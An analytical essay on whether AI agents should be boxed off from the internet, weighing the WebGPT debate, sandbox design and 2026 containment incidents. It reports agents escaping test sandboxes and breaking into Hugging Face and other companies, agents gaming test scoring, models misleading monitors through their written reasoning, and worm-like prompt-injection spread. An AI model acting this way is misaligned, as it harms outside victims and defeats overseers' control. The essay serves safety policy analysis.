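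Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They alleged that the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, and that the coordination had begun to take shape with the July letter. The four named plaintiffs objected to rivals choosing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

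If the plaintiffs are right, a company may slow down alone and risk losing ground to its rivals, but it may not agree with them to slow down together. Only the government could then change the incentives, and it showed little interest in doing so. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

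*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. Altman's view that work could start without one gives that charge some support. But within a week, the lawsuit showed that the fear of legal trouble had some basis, whatever a court eventually decides. An exemption limited to sharing safety tests would also give companies fewer chances to collude than one that let them agree on release dates.

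On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm still gains by breaking a voluntary promise. Audits could help if they let companies verify each other's restraint, but companies have little restraint to verify when the accord encourages them all to press ahead.

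Money is another obstacle to slowing AI development. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) considered the laboratories' agreement a rare moment but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

### How much room developers had

Firms in the fixed market face a dilemma only if enough customers switch. Suppose a firm that connects alone takes in 55 instead of 70 and leaves its rival with 45. It earns 45 after losses of 10, less than the 50 it would earn if both restricted. If its rival connects, the firm earns 45 by restricting and 40 by connecting. Both firms therefore restrict without any agreement, because the customers they could win are worth less than the accidents would cost.

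Business customers could create this situation by paying for safety. Some already examine agents closely, as Anthropic found when companies complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Developers may also copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

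Most businesses probably want an agent that can reach their systems under rules they control, rather than one with no access. A developer can sell this alongside a looser version, as OpenAI does with Codex. Cautious customers can therefore get a safe configuration while the developer still offers a dangerous one to everybody else. The cautious customers' demand gives developers more reason to build good controls than to keep agents disconnected.

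Leading companies also had more time to wait than talk of a race implies. In the 2013 model, the leading team can be safer the further ahead it is, and in the 2026 experiment, players who fell behind took more risks. OpenAI kept Codex's internet access off by default and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, and both companies remained at the front of the industry. But the success of Kimi K3 suggests that a lead can be short, and a company may learn how much time it had only after losing its lead.

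The claim that someone else would do it anyway deserves particular suspicion because it can be true for every company at once. In the fixed market, each firm can honestly point to the other as the rival that would connect anyway. A launch can also help make the claim true. Participants in the race experiment responded to their opponents' last move, and if developers do the same, a company that releases a less restricted agent makes others more likely to follow.

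Competition is a weaker excuse for giving systems broad access than for keeping up the pace of research. An outsider can't easily see how fast a rival is training its next model, so an agreement to slow down needs new ways of checking. But anyone can install a rival's agent and see whether it has a sandbox, what it does by default and how easily a user can switch the limits off. If developers wanted a common minimum, such as no full access mode on a computer that holds personal files, they could check each other's products on the day of release. They would still need a government rule or clear legal guidance to agree on it safely, and they couldn't see how much access rivals give systems inside their own companies.

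## The argument that isolation buys little safety

Some AI safety researchers argue that cutting a system off from the internet removes little of the danger, so a developer that connects it doesn't give up much safety. Customer demand and competition, by contrast, can lead a developer to connect an agent even if it accepts that isolation would be safer.

Researchers often call this kind of isolation "boxing". In 2022 several of them argued about it at length when discussing WebGPT, an OpenAI experiment that let a language model search the live web.

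### How WebGPT browsed

WebGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only browser. At each step, the software gave the model the question, part of the current page and a summary of its actions so far. The model then issued one command from a short list, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling or saving a quotation. After at most 100 actions, it wrote an answer based on the saved quotations and cited them.

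Nakano and colleagues trained the model on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose the better of two answers, and used most of them to train a second model to predict those choices. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, and the software kept the one the second model rated highest.

Evaluators preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. The 56% doesn't measure what web access added, because the demonstrators had the same browser. On a test built around common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, a higher share than for GPT-3 without a browser, though WebGPT had also had extra training. It still did worse than people, partly because it sometimes quoted unreliable sites.

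OpenAI acknowledged that even following a link can have side effects. Some websites log a user out or delete a file when a browser requests a certain address, although opening a page isn't supposed to change anything. OpenAI thought the model was nowhere near capable enough to exploit such effects dangerously, but warned that "these risks increase with model capability".

OpenAI also warned that a sufficiently capable model could pick sources that people would find convincing, even if those sources gave an unfair picture of the evidence. OpenAI had already seen signs of this. A model could do the same with a library of stored pages, without a live connection.

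### Hilton's four steps

Jacob Hilton, who led the WebGPT project, responded to the worry that work like his would encourage researchers to let AI "out of the box". He took the worry seriously but thought the case for it was weak. His reasoning has four steps:

- As AI improves, it needs less access to the outside world to cause unintended harm.
- Restrictions therefore have to be heavy to make a meaningful difference to safety.
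- Heavy restrictions impose large costs on research.
- Those costs are hard to justify.

The argument's first step is plausible. GPT-3 could have done little damage with an open internet connection, while a far more capable model might do damage with one email account, or just by giving its user bad advice.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. A little access may be enough for some harm, but more access can still add to it. An agent that can write to a whole company, for example, may mislead thousands of people instead of one. Hilton's conclusion holds only if extra access makes little difference once a model has enough to do harm. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about AI risk, questioned this. He expected even moderate limits to help, for instance by making it harder for a model to learn how the outside world works and how to manipulate people.

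How much restriction hinders research depends on the project. WebGPT needed web pages, but most of its questions came from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and few of those depend on recent news. A large collection of stored pages might have been enough for many of them. Nakano and colleagues chose Microsoft's search engine, Bing, because it was already powerful and covered many up-to-date documents. Using it spared them the real work of building a search system, but Hilton called the drawbacks of restriction large without giving a figure.

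Hilton still wanted researchers to evaluate the risks before they started and to monitor their models. He also wanted them to think carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. WebGPT only had to read, but an agent that sends email or repairs a live server is useful because of its side effects. A developer can still train such an agent on mock accounts and servers.

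### A weaker model with more access

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human preferences, defended WebGPT on different grounds. He believed that the greatest danger came from models that pursue their goals in ways people don't understand, or that only appear to share their developers' aims. Making models more capable brings that danger closer. A developer can get the same amount of useful work from a very capable model with little access or a less capable model with more access, and Christiano thought the second was the better choice.

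Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Suppose that useful work equals ability times access, and that danger also rises with both, but with one of them counting more heavily than the other:

| Model | Ability | Access | Useful work | Danger = ability² × access | Danger = ability × access² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable, restricted | 10 | 3 | 30 | 300 | 90 |
| Less capable, connected | 5 | 6 | 30 | 150 | 180 |

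Both models do the same amount of work. The connected model is half as dangerous as the restricted one if danger rises faster with ability than with access, and twice as dangerous if the reverse is true.

Christiano thought that ability mattered more than isolation. He considered web access a minor opportunity compared with others that a developer would want to give an AI system, such as internal access and a role in improving the next system. He also thought that other AI systems are the main obstacle to an AI uprising, and that isolation adds only a little difficulty. A commenter in the same debate objected that ability isn't a single quantity. The commenter argued that isolation can control what a model knows, so a developer might build one that is brilliant at its task and ignorant of much else.

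Christiano also thought that boxing could backfire. If people believe a box makes a hostile AI safe, they may build one, and a single leak would then be catastrophic. The strength of this objection depends on how much more danger developers accept because they trust the box. Suppose a model with open access would do serious damage in one task out of 1,000, and a box prevents 95% of these cases. The rate falls to one in 20,000. If the box makes the developer willing to run a model that is 20 times more dangerous, the rate goes back up to one in 1,000. With a model only twice as dangerous, the rate would be one in 10,000, and the box would still be well worth having.

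A larger problem with applying Christiano's argument to later products is that it favours more access in exchange for less ability, and developers have since increased both. Anthropic gave its more capable models of 2026 a level of internal access that it would have refused a year earlier. A company could use the argument to defend connecting an older, weaker model while it delayed a stronger one, but not to justify connecting its strongest model.

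### Habryka's objections

Habryka didn't think that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was dangerous in itself, but he objected to the direction of the research. In his view, more direct access to the world was one of the most obvious ways for AI to do more harm, and a leading laboratory's main job was to take obvious precautions. He accepted that isolating AI systems was burdensome, but he feared that a laboratory that skipped a precaution for that reason had the kind of attitude that would lead to human extinction.

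No developer can take every precaution, so Habryka's argument holds only if isolation works, which Hilton and Christiano doubted. His point is still a good reply to anyone who accepts that isolation would help and rejects it only because it is inconvenient, particularly someone at a company that has publicly warned how dangerous its technology may become.

Habryka's second objection was that WebGPT was roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet". Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to do more of whatever earns a high score. He expected that doing this on the live web would reward a model for acting as an agent where its actions could have many permanent side effects and nobody could supervise them properly.

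Christiano replied that WebGPT was scored on people's judgements of its answers and browsing, not on its long-term effects on the world. The published results also weaken the objection, because Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of the versions they evaluated after finding that it added little once the software could choose among many answers. However, they did use it in other experiments, and OpenAI listed web access during training as a new risk. The objection applies better to later agents that are scored on completing a task on live websites.

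Developers could deal with this by keeping a model isolated during training and connecting it afterwards. Habryka agreed that it made little sense to train a model online and then disconnect it in the hope that it was safe.

Christiano roughly estimated that WebGPT accounted for less than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, since the project used about 4–5% of the company's research staff. Much of the gap arose because Habryka included the chance that WebGPT would attract money and speed up the whole field. Christiano meant only direct risk, which he thought came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and releasing AI to the public.

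Christiano accepted that counting indirect effects would bring his estimate closer to the project's share of OpenAI's work. He thought the best argument against WebGPT was that it was a "cool thing to do with AI" and might increase interest in the area. However, Facebook's researchers had published a model with access to a search engine six months earlier. That model could only write a query and receive documents, while WebGPT could follow links and begin new searches.

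The argument seems to have influenced OpenAI's decision to connect WebGPT to the internet. Christiano said he had talked to the WebGPT team early on and told them that the case for significant risk was very weak. He believed the project would probably not have happened if the arguments that it was harmful had been more convincing. He had only indirect knowledge of how OpenAI made decisions, and he feared the company was fairly likely to do risky things in other cases despite good arguments against them. Still, his account is evidence that some people at OpenAI connected this model partly because they thought isolation would achieve little. WebGPT was a small research project with no customers, so the same reason may have counted for less once there were products to sell.

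### Safe but useless

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI, describe isolating an AI as a dilemma in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A developer could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them. The AI inside would be "safe, but useless", because it couldn't cure cancer or invent anything.

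Suppose the developer lets the AI talk to only one person, Alice, who will build the technology it invents. The developer wants inventions that no human could come up with, so Alice will almost certainly have to do things she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act in the physical world through her. She may follow every rule and still build something with a hidden purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any channel that lets an AI do useful work also lets it do harm.

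Alice can do harm without opening the box, so the dilemma doesn't depend on whether an AI could persuade her to open it. People often take it to be a claim about persuasion, and Yudkowsky did once play a boxed AI in a private chat and talk a human gatekeeper, who had staked $20 on refusing, into letting him out. But one game between two people is weak evidence.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Hilton all think that a sufficiently capable AI can do harm with very little access, so a moderate restriction gives little protection. Hilton took this as a reason not to burden research with heavy restrictions, while Yudkowsky and Soares take it as a reason not to build such an AI until people know how to make one that wants good outcomes.

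They can reach opposite conclusions because the premise is only about what isolation can do, not how likely the AI is to cause harm if it gets the chance. Hilton was defending work with a weak model, at a time when he thought the stakes were still low. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about a superintelligence that its makers don't know how to align. Christiano agreed with them that developers shouldn't build an AI at all unless they can build one that won't harm people when no one is watching it. He was more hopeful that developers could.

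The dilemma is weaker when people can check the work. A programmer can read a short repair and run the tests, and a computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the system that produced the work. Alice's problem arises when nobody can tell what the invention will do. Much of what agents now produce falls between these cases. For example, a tired reviewer could check a change to thousands of lines of code but probably won't.

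Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that developers would isolate their systems even if isolation worked. An AI that can read email and use the web earns more money, and a company that isolated its system would leave the future to a more reckless competitor. They also wrote that developers don't give AI internet access during training. WebGPT is an early exception.

### Systems that can do damage but can't get out

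The shared premise is about very capable AI. It is harder to defend for a less capable system that could do serious damage online but couldn't get out of a well-built sandbox. For example, an agent that is good at guessing weak passwords might break into a hundred badly protected companies in a night if it had an open connection. Inside the sandbox it couldn't break into any of them, and its owner could still use it to write and test programs.

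Isolation clearly makes this system safer, though not completely safe. The agent could still put a flaw in the code it hands over, but someone would have to accept the code and run it. That gives people a chance to notice the flaw and limits the damage to places where they use the code. Hilton himself mentioned the argument that AI would pass through a stage like this, and that bad precedents could make it more dangerous. He didn't find the argument persuasive but was interested in hearing a better version.

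The case for boxing at this stage depends partly on how long the stage lasts. If it lasted only a month, few developers would think it worth building everything around a sandbox. OpenAI's decisions suggest that it lasts much longer. More than three years after WebGPT, the company launched Codex without internet access and counted isolation as a defence against three of the four risks it had identified. It would have had no reason to do so if it thought only extreme restrictions worked.

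By 2026 some models could get out of some sandboxes, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four events that people tend to confuse. AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and out of their own containment. The other two events, full escape and infiltration by an AI insider, were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. A sandbox that a system can break out of may still help to prevent full escape, for example by delaying the system until someone notices.

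One sandbox's failure also doesn't show that a better one would have failed. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thought that an openly available model from 2025 could have done much the same with the right software around it. He wrote that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes". In separate incidents at Anthropic, a misunderstanding had left the internet connected, so Claude didn't have to break out.

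Whether a system is at this in-between stage therefore depends on the sandbox as well as the model. In the earlier hypothetical example, the sandbox cut serious damage from one task in 1,000 to one in 20,000. If a later model is better at escaping and the same sandbox stops only half the damage, the rate rises to one in 2,000. The sandbox is then much less effective, but removing it would still double the damage. The developer could also build a stronger sandbox.

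The part of Hilton's argument that has held up best is that stronger isolation has greater drawbacks. In 2025 James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed Guillotine, a design for containing powerful models. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the Harvard research centre that Mickens directs, it would have no network connection, enforce its limits in hardware and include fail-safes, much like the containment structure of a nuclear power plant. A laboratory might accept these restrictions for a few dangerous experiments, but is unlikely to accept them for an agent that answers customers' email.

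Hilton's argument also covers only one source of harm, the model's unintended behaviour. A sandbox can protect against outside attackers and simple mistakes even if the model could escape it, because in those cases the model may not be trying to escape. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that got past the automated approval in Claude Code about 80% of the time, as Willison reported. In a few runs, Claude detected the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but the automated check blocked its command. Rehberger recommended running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their outgoing connections and keeping passwords away from them.

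### Schneier, Green and Nadella

The break-in at Hugging Face brought the question to a wider audience. In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, called all attempts at control "futile". He meant measures such as these:

- allowing only selected users to have a model
- export controls on models and chips
- blocking certain kinds of request
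- compulsory kill switches
- a pause in AI research

Schneier argued that most such measures apply in only one country, and that most have no effect on models that people run on their own computers. He estimated that any American technical lead is a few months, and pointed out that smaller models with better software around them could match the most advanced ones. Restrictions can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help analyse the attack because OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on cybersecurity work kept it from using their leading models. Schneier concluded that defenders need the best AI available.

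Schneier's essay gives a developer no reason to stop containing its own systems. It is about whether governments and companies can keep dangerous abilities out of other people's hands, and its list doesn't include sandboxes. A sandbox has a smaller purpose, which is to stop one developer's agent from doing damage. If OpenAI contains its agents well, criminals can still download a model and attack a hospital, but OpenAI's own agents won't attack it.

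Part of the essay even supports containment. Schneier compares AI models to genies, which grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted. People can't write down everything they mean, so he expects this to remain possible however carefully they word their instructions. If so, a developer has good reason to limit what an agent can access as well as what it is told to do.

A month later Schneier (2026) did discuss sandboxes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoting a tester who had found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine could not hold an agent skilled at hacking. The test involved a model specialised in cybersecurity, so it is weaker evidence about an office assistant, and it does not show how well a purpose-built sandbox would work.

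The cryptographer Matthew Green raised a different problem, which is that separate sandboxes can share a channel. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, presents himself mostly as a referee of other people's arguments. In a passage that Willison quotes, he describes agents in separate sandboxes that found they could change each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software.

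Green then imagines the same thing with personal agents such as Meta's Muse, which share channels like email, Slack and WhatsApp. In his scenario, a message takes control of one agent, which then sends the message to the next. He compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. According to Green, OpenAI's researchers had evidence that models would pass on such self-copying instructions, but nobody had yet seen this outside tests.

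This is an everyday version of the dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and it doesn't require superintelligence. A personal agent has to read and send messages to be useful, and a harmful instruction can spread through those messages. But a worm also shows why partial limits are valuable. If each hijacked agent passes the instruction to three others on average, the number of new cases triples at every step. A limit on outgoing messages that cuts the average to 0.8 blocks fewer than three-quarters of the infections each agent would otherwise cause. But each round is then smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about five agents in total for each one infected at the start.

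In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models as they treat powerful employees. An employee with access to important systems can make a mistake or come under someone else's influence without being malicious. Companies therefore check who people are, give them only the access they need, keep records and put boundaries between systems. Nadella wanted to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so that the company using a model decides what the model may do.

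Nadella concluded that the controls on a model's access and actions must be outside the model, an idea he traced to computer security in the 1970s. He didn't want to leave this job to other models, because a company that uses one AI to watch another may end up with several systems that nobody understands. He also thought it wasn't enough to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, because that reasoning may not reflect how it actually made its decision.

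Nadella's proposal answers the claim that only heavy restriction helps. Companies restrict what their accountants can access without isolating them. The comparison is limited, because an employee works at human speed and can lose a job or go to prison, while a company may run a thousand copies of one model, all with the same weakness. Nadella also asked for systems whose actions people can "always" contain, which the virtual machine in Schneier's post could not guarantee. Microsoft sells security and cloud software, so it would benefit if customers bought their controls separately from their models.

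Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, reported that the heads of the security company Palo Alto Networks and the software company Box quickly backed Nadella. She also wrote that agents often need outside tools and data, and that stronger isolation won't stop them from doing something unintended with access they legitimately have. Zibi Braniecki, a researcher at Perplexity, told her that an "on-off" control couldn't solve this problem. His team was working on more precise limits and on separate AI systems to monitor agents.

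CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, makes the same point with an agent that handled gym reservations. The agent's limits specified which service it could contact, but not whose reservations it could act on. A sandbox can block every other website and still let such an agent act on a stranger's booking, so the gym also has to restrict the agent to its user's reservations.

Microsoft has tried a compromise of this kind with Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud services. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, explains that human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials kept it autonomous but increased the risk. Microsoft therefore moved control out of the model and into the software around it, which Jaloza calls a "safer middle". This is Microsoft's account of its own product, but it describes a job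 that an agent can't do in isolation. For work like that, the practical choice is how much access to give the agent, and a developer can reduce the danger without removing the connection.

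## The argument that developers learn about risk by connecting systems

Some developers and testers think that connecting AI systems can make them safer in the long run, because people find out what goes wrong. Some mean *gradual release*, which gives the public limited systems first so that problems show up while the possible damage is still small. Others mean *realistic testing*, which gives a system internet access during a test because a sealed test may understate what the system can do.

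A developer can accept gradual release and testing on the live internet independently. It could test a model entirely offline and then release it slowly, or test it on the live internet and never release it.

OpenAI has defended gradual release for years. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that releasing steadily more powerful systems would give people time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low. A month later OpenAI applied the idea to internet access, giving ChatGPT plugins to a small group of users first to study real use and safety problems. The company also wrote that it would change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms from release shifted.

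The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run realistic tests. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave models open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what they could do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks.

### What both ideas assume

Both ideas depend on four premises:

- Failures appear early, before systems become very dangerous or very common.
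- Someone notices them.
- The damage is small.
- Developers apply the lessons in time.

A small first release limits harm only if the developer finds the problem before expanding the release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer gives an agent to 1,000 people who each run 20 tasks a day, and the agent harms an outsider in one task out of 10,000. That makes two failures a day, so the trial causes two failures if the developer notices and fixes the fault after one day, and 144 if that takes 72 days. If the developer sees no trouble in the first 30 days and expands the trial to 10,000 people, the total by day 72 is 900.

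### The failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, with their usual safeguards removed, when agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the models had been loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised, and had also broken into other companies.

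OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate at the company for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used a message board that nobody had authorised. The agents found a way to cheat on the hacking test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

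OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude entered the live systems of three organisations during tests that should have been offline. In the most serious case, it got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that Claude published ran on 15 real systems.

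In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some from runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately connected its test to the internet. Cyber Daily reported that AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the attempts failed and did no harm that AISI knew of.

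The rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to Claude Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs. If both counts cover the same tests, the other models together overstepped in one run out of 79.

### Whether failures appear early, and who notices

Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to suit what they were doing, and had acted recklessly to finish a task. It had already described milder forms of both problems in its system cards. Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials.

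Some failures appear late, however. During an automated test on 18 July, nine months after Anthropic released the model, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A small trial can also miss rare faults, for the same reason one user's experience does.

Once a failure had happened, the developer or tester took anywhere from three days to about seven months to notice it:

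| Failure | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters real systems | January | August |
| Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July | April | 24 July |
| OpenAI's agents leave their sandboxes | July | Several days later |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false police tip | 18 July | 28 September |
| Agents in AISI's test target real organisations | From 25 July | 28 July |

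AISI was the quickest, perhaps partly because it knew its agents were online. Anthropic believed its tests were cut off from the internet, so it had less reason to look for activity there. This is one reason to connect tests deliberately. But AISI still took three days, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that it had no purpose-built system for monitoring the test live.

The victims often did not notice either. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected anything. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said there might be victims "we might not know about" (quoted in The Next Web, *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches*, 2026).

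Developers learn much more from gradual release about problems that affect their customers than about harm to other people. The users whose files Codex deleted in July 2026 complained in public, and OpenAI changed the software within about five weeks. Someone who doesn't use the product but is harmed by it may never learn that an AI agent was involved.

Developers also rely on transcripts to learn what happened, and transcripts can be misleading. In the OpenAI case, 7% of the transcripts investigators examined were false, according to noze. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

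### Whether the damage was small

Most of the known damage in 2026 was limited. The Center for AI Safety judged the damage from the July break-ins to be limited, and police treated the false tip as spam. If the purpose of connecting systems is to have minor accidents before serious ones, these cases fit that purpose fairly well.

Some of this was luck. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped attacking a company once it concluded that the company was real, but the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. The agents were also trying to complete tests, not to cause as much harm as possible, so the damage they did is a poor measure of how much they could have done.

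Another weakness of gradual release is that it limits only the number of users, while an agent on the open internet can harm people who have never used it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test and had no customers. Claude's software package reached 15 systems from a single run. A cautious release schedule would not have prevented either incident, but a working sandbox would have prevented the Claude incident. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

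In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. It would be the last if a later system did far more damage the first time it failed, or hid the failure better. Nobody can tell from the small accidents so far whether the next one will also be small.

### Whether developers apply the lessons

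Developers did change their practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes new rules for hacking tests of models with reduced safeguards:

- The test runs in a sandbox with no internet access unless there is a specific reason for an exception.
- The tester checks the sandbox before each test.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution, because agents look elsewhere when it has none.
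- A monitor watches the run and can stop it.

Under the rules, testers should also now tell the model not to use the internet. In the July incidents, Claude's instructions falsely stated that it had no internet access. The new instruction still makes sense if someone has left a connection open by mistake.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that AISI ended its tests and isolated the systems involved. AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. Internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests. OpenAI wanted its new monitoring to alert safety staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes.

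These are real improvements, but most of them are ordinary precautions, such as making sure a sealed test is actually sealed, and their value was clear before any break-in. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April, and acknowledged after the incidents that it had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic mainly learned from the incidents where it had failed to take these precautions.

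Anthropic also learned that its first explanation of why its models had attacked real organisations was wrong. In July, it thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. It changed its mind by September, after rerunning Mythos 5 with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better settings and clearer instructions would have solved most of the problem if the first explanation had been right, but the revised one means that training has to change too.

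Early reports of the OpenAI incident also needed correcting. They described agents stealing the answers to a test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. A developer who responded to the early reports by protecting the answer files would do little to stop agents from studying the scoring system.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation into the cause should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. Developers can release new models sooner. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 eight days before its September analysis appeared. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 took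 severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, but Anthropic still couldn't identify a single root cause.

Lessons also have to reach other organisations. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test began four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. One developer's accident makes the others safer only if that developer shares what it found. Google's Gemini entered three real companies' websites during a security test in May, but Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic did publish its findings and urged other developers to search their own records.

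### The debate about realistic tests

In August, security specialists debated whether to deliberately connect test sandboxes to the internet. Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers, was at the centre of the debate because the four Claude incidents had happened in its test environments. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, argued that measuring a model's abilities required getting it "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario".

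Lahav makes a good technical point that a sealed test may make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 9,000 chance of breaking into any one company. It will almost always fail in a test with a single mock company. On the open internet, an agent that tries 9,000 companies has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one, if each attempt is independent. In one of the July incidents, Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a company. Real attackers can also look up known weaknesses and download tools, which an agent in a sealed test can't do.

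Irregular also has a commercial interest in realism, since realistic tests are part of what it sells, and its earlier connections will look less like mistakes if live access becomes normal. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the tests had internet access for realism and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. Anthropic calls the connection a misconfiguration that neither side knew about. These accounts are hard to reconcile, unless some people at Irregular connected the environment on purpose and others wrongly assumed it was isolated.

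Federico Charosky, founder of the Scottish security company Quorum Cyber, argued that models were already being tested on the internet, whether or not anyone had intended it. That is true of some tests, but accidents do not justify making the practice permanent. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that independent testing was essential. This supports letting outsiders test models, which they can also do offline.

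Realistic testing looks more useful when the aim is to learn what a model *will* do rather than what it *can* do. AISI set out to measure hacking ability and found that some agents would act against real people without permission, which a sealed test with nobody else to attack could not have shown. The agents sometimes did this even when they could have solved the challenge as intended, so a faulty test does not explain every case.

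The danger is that testers remove a model's safeguards to see its full abilities, then connect the unprotected model to the systems of people who have not agreed to take part. An internet connection can also distort a test's results, as it did with BrowseComp. In two of that test's 1,266 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

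Anthropic asked for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk, while keeping most of its own hacking tests offline. Its August rules still allowed live access if the company and the outside tester could reliably detect and stop an agent that went too far. Less than six weeks later, it became stricter about its own tests.

### Anthropic disconnects its tests

On 9 October Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said it would restore access after confirming that its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the behaviours into four kinds:

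- *Running commands on someone else's server.* Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, and ended up running commands on the university's server.
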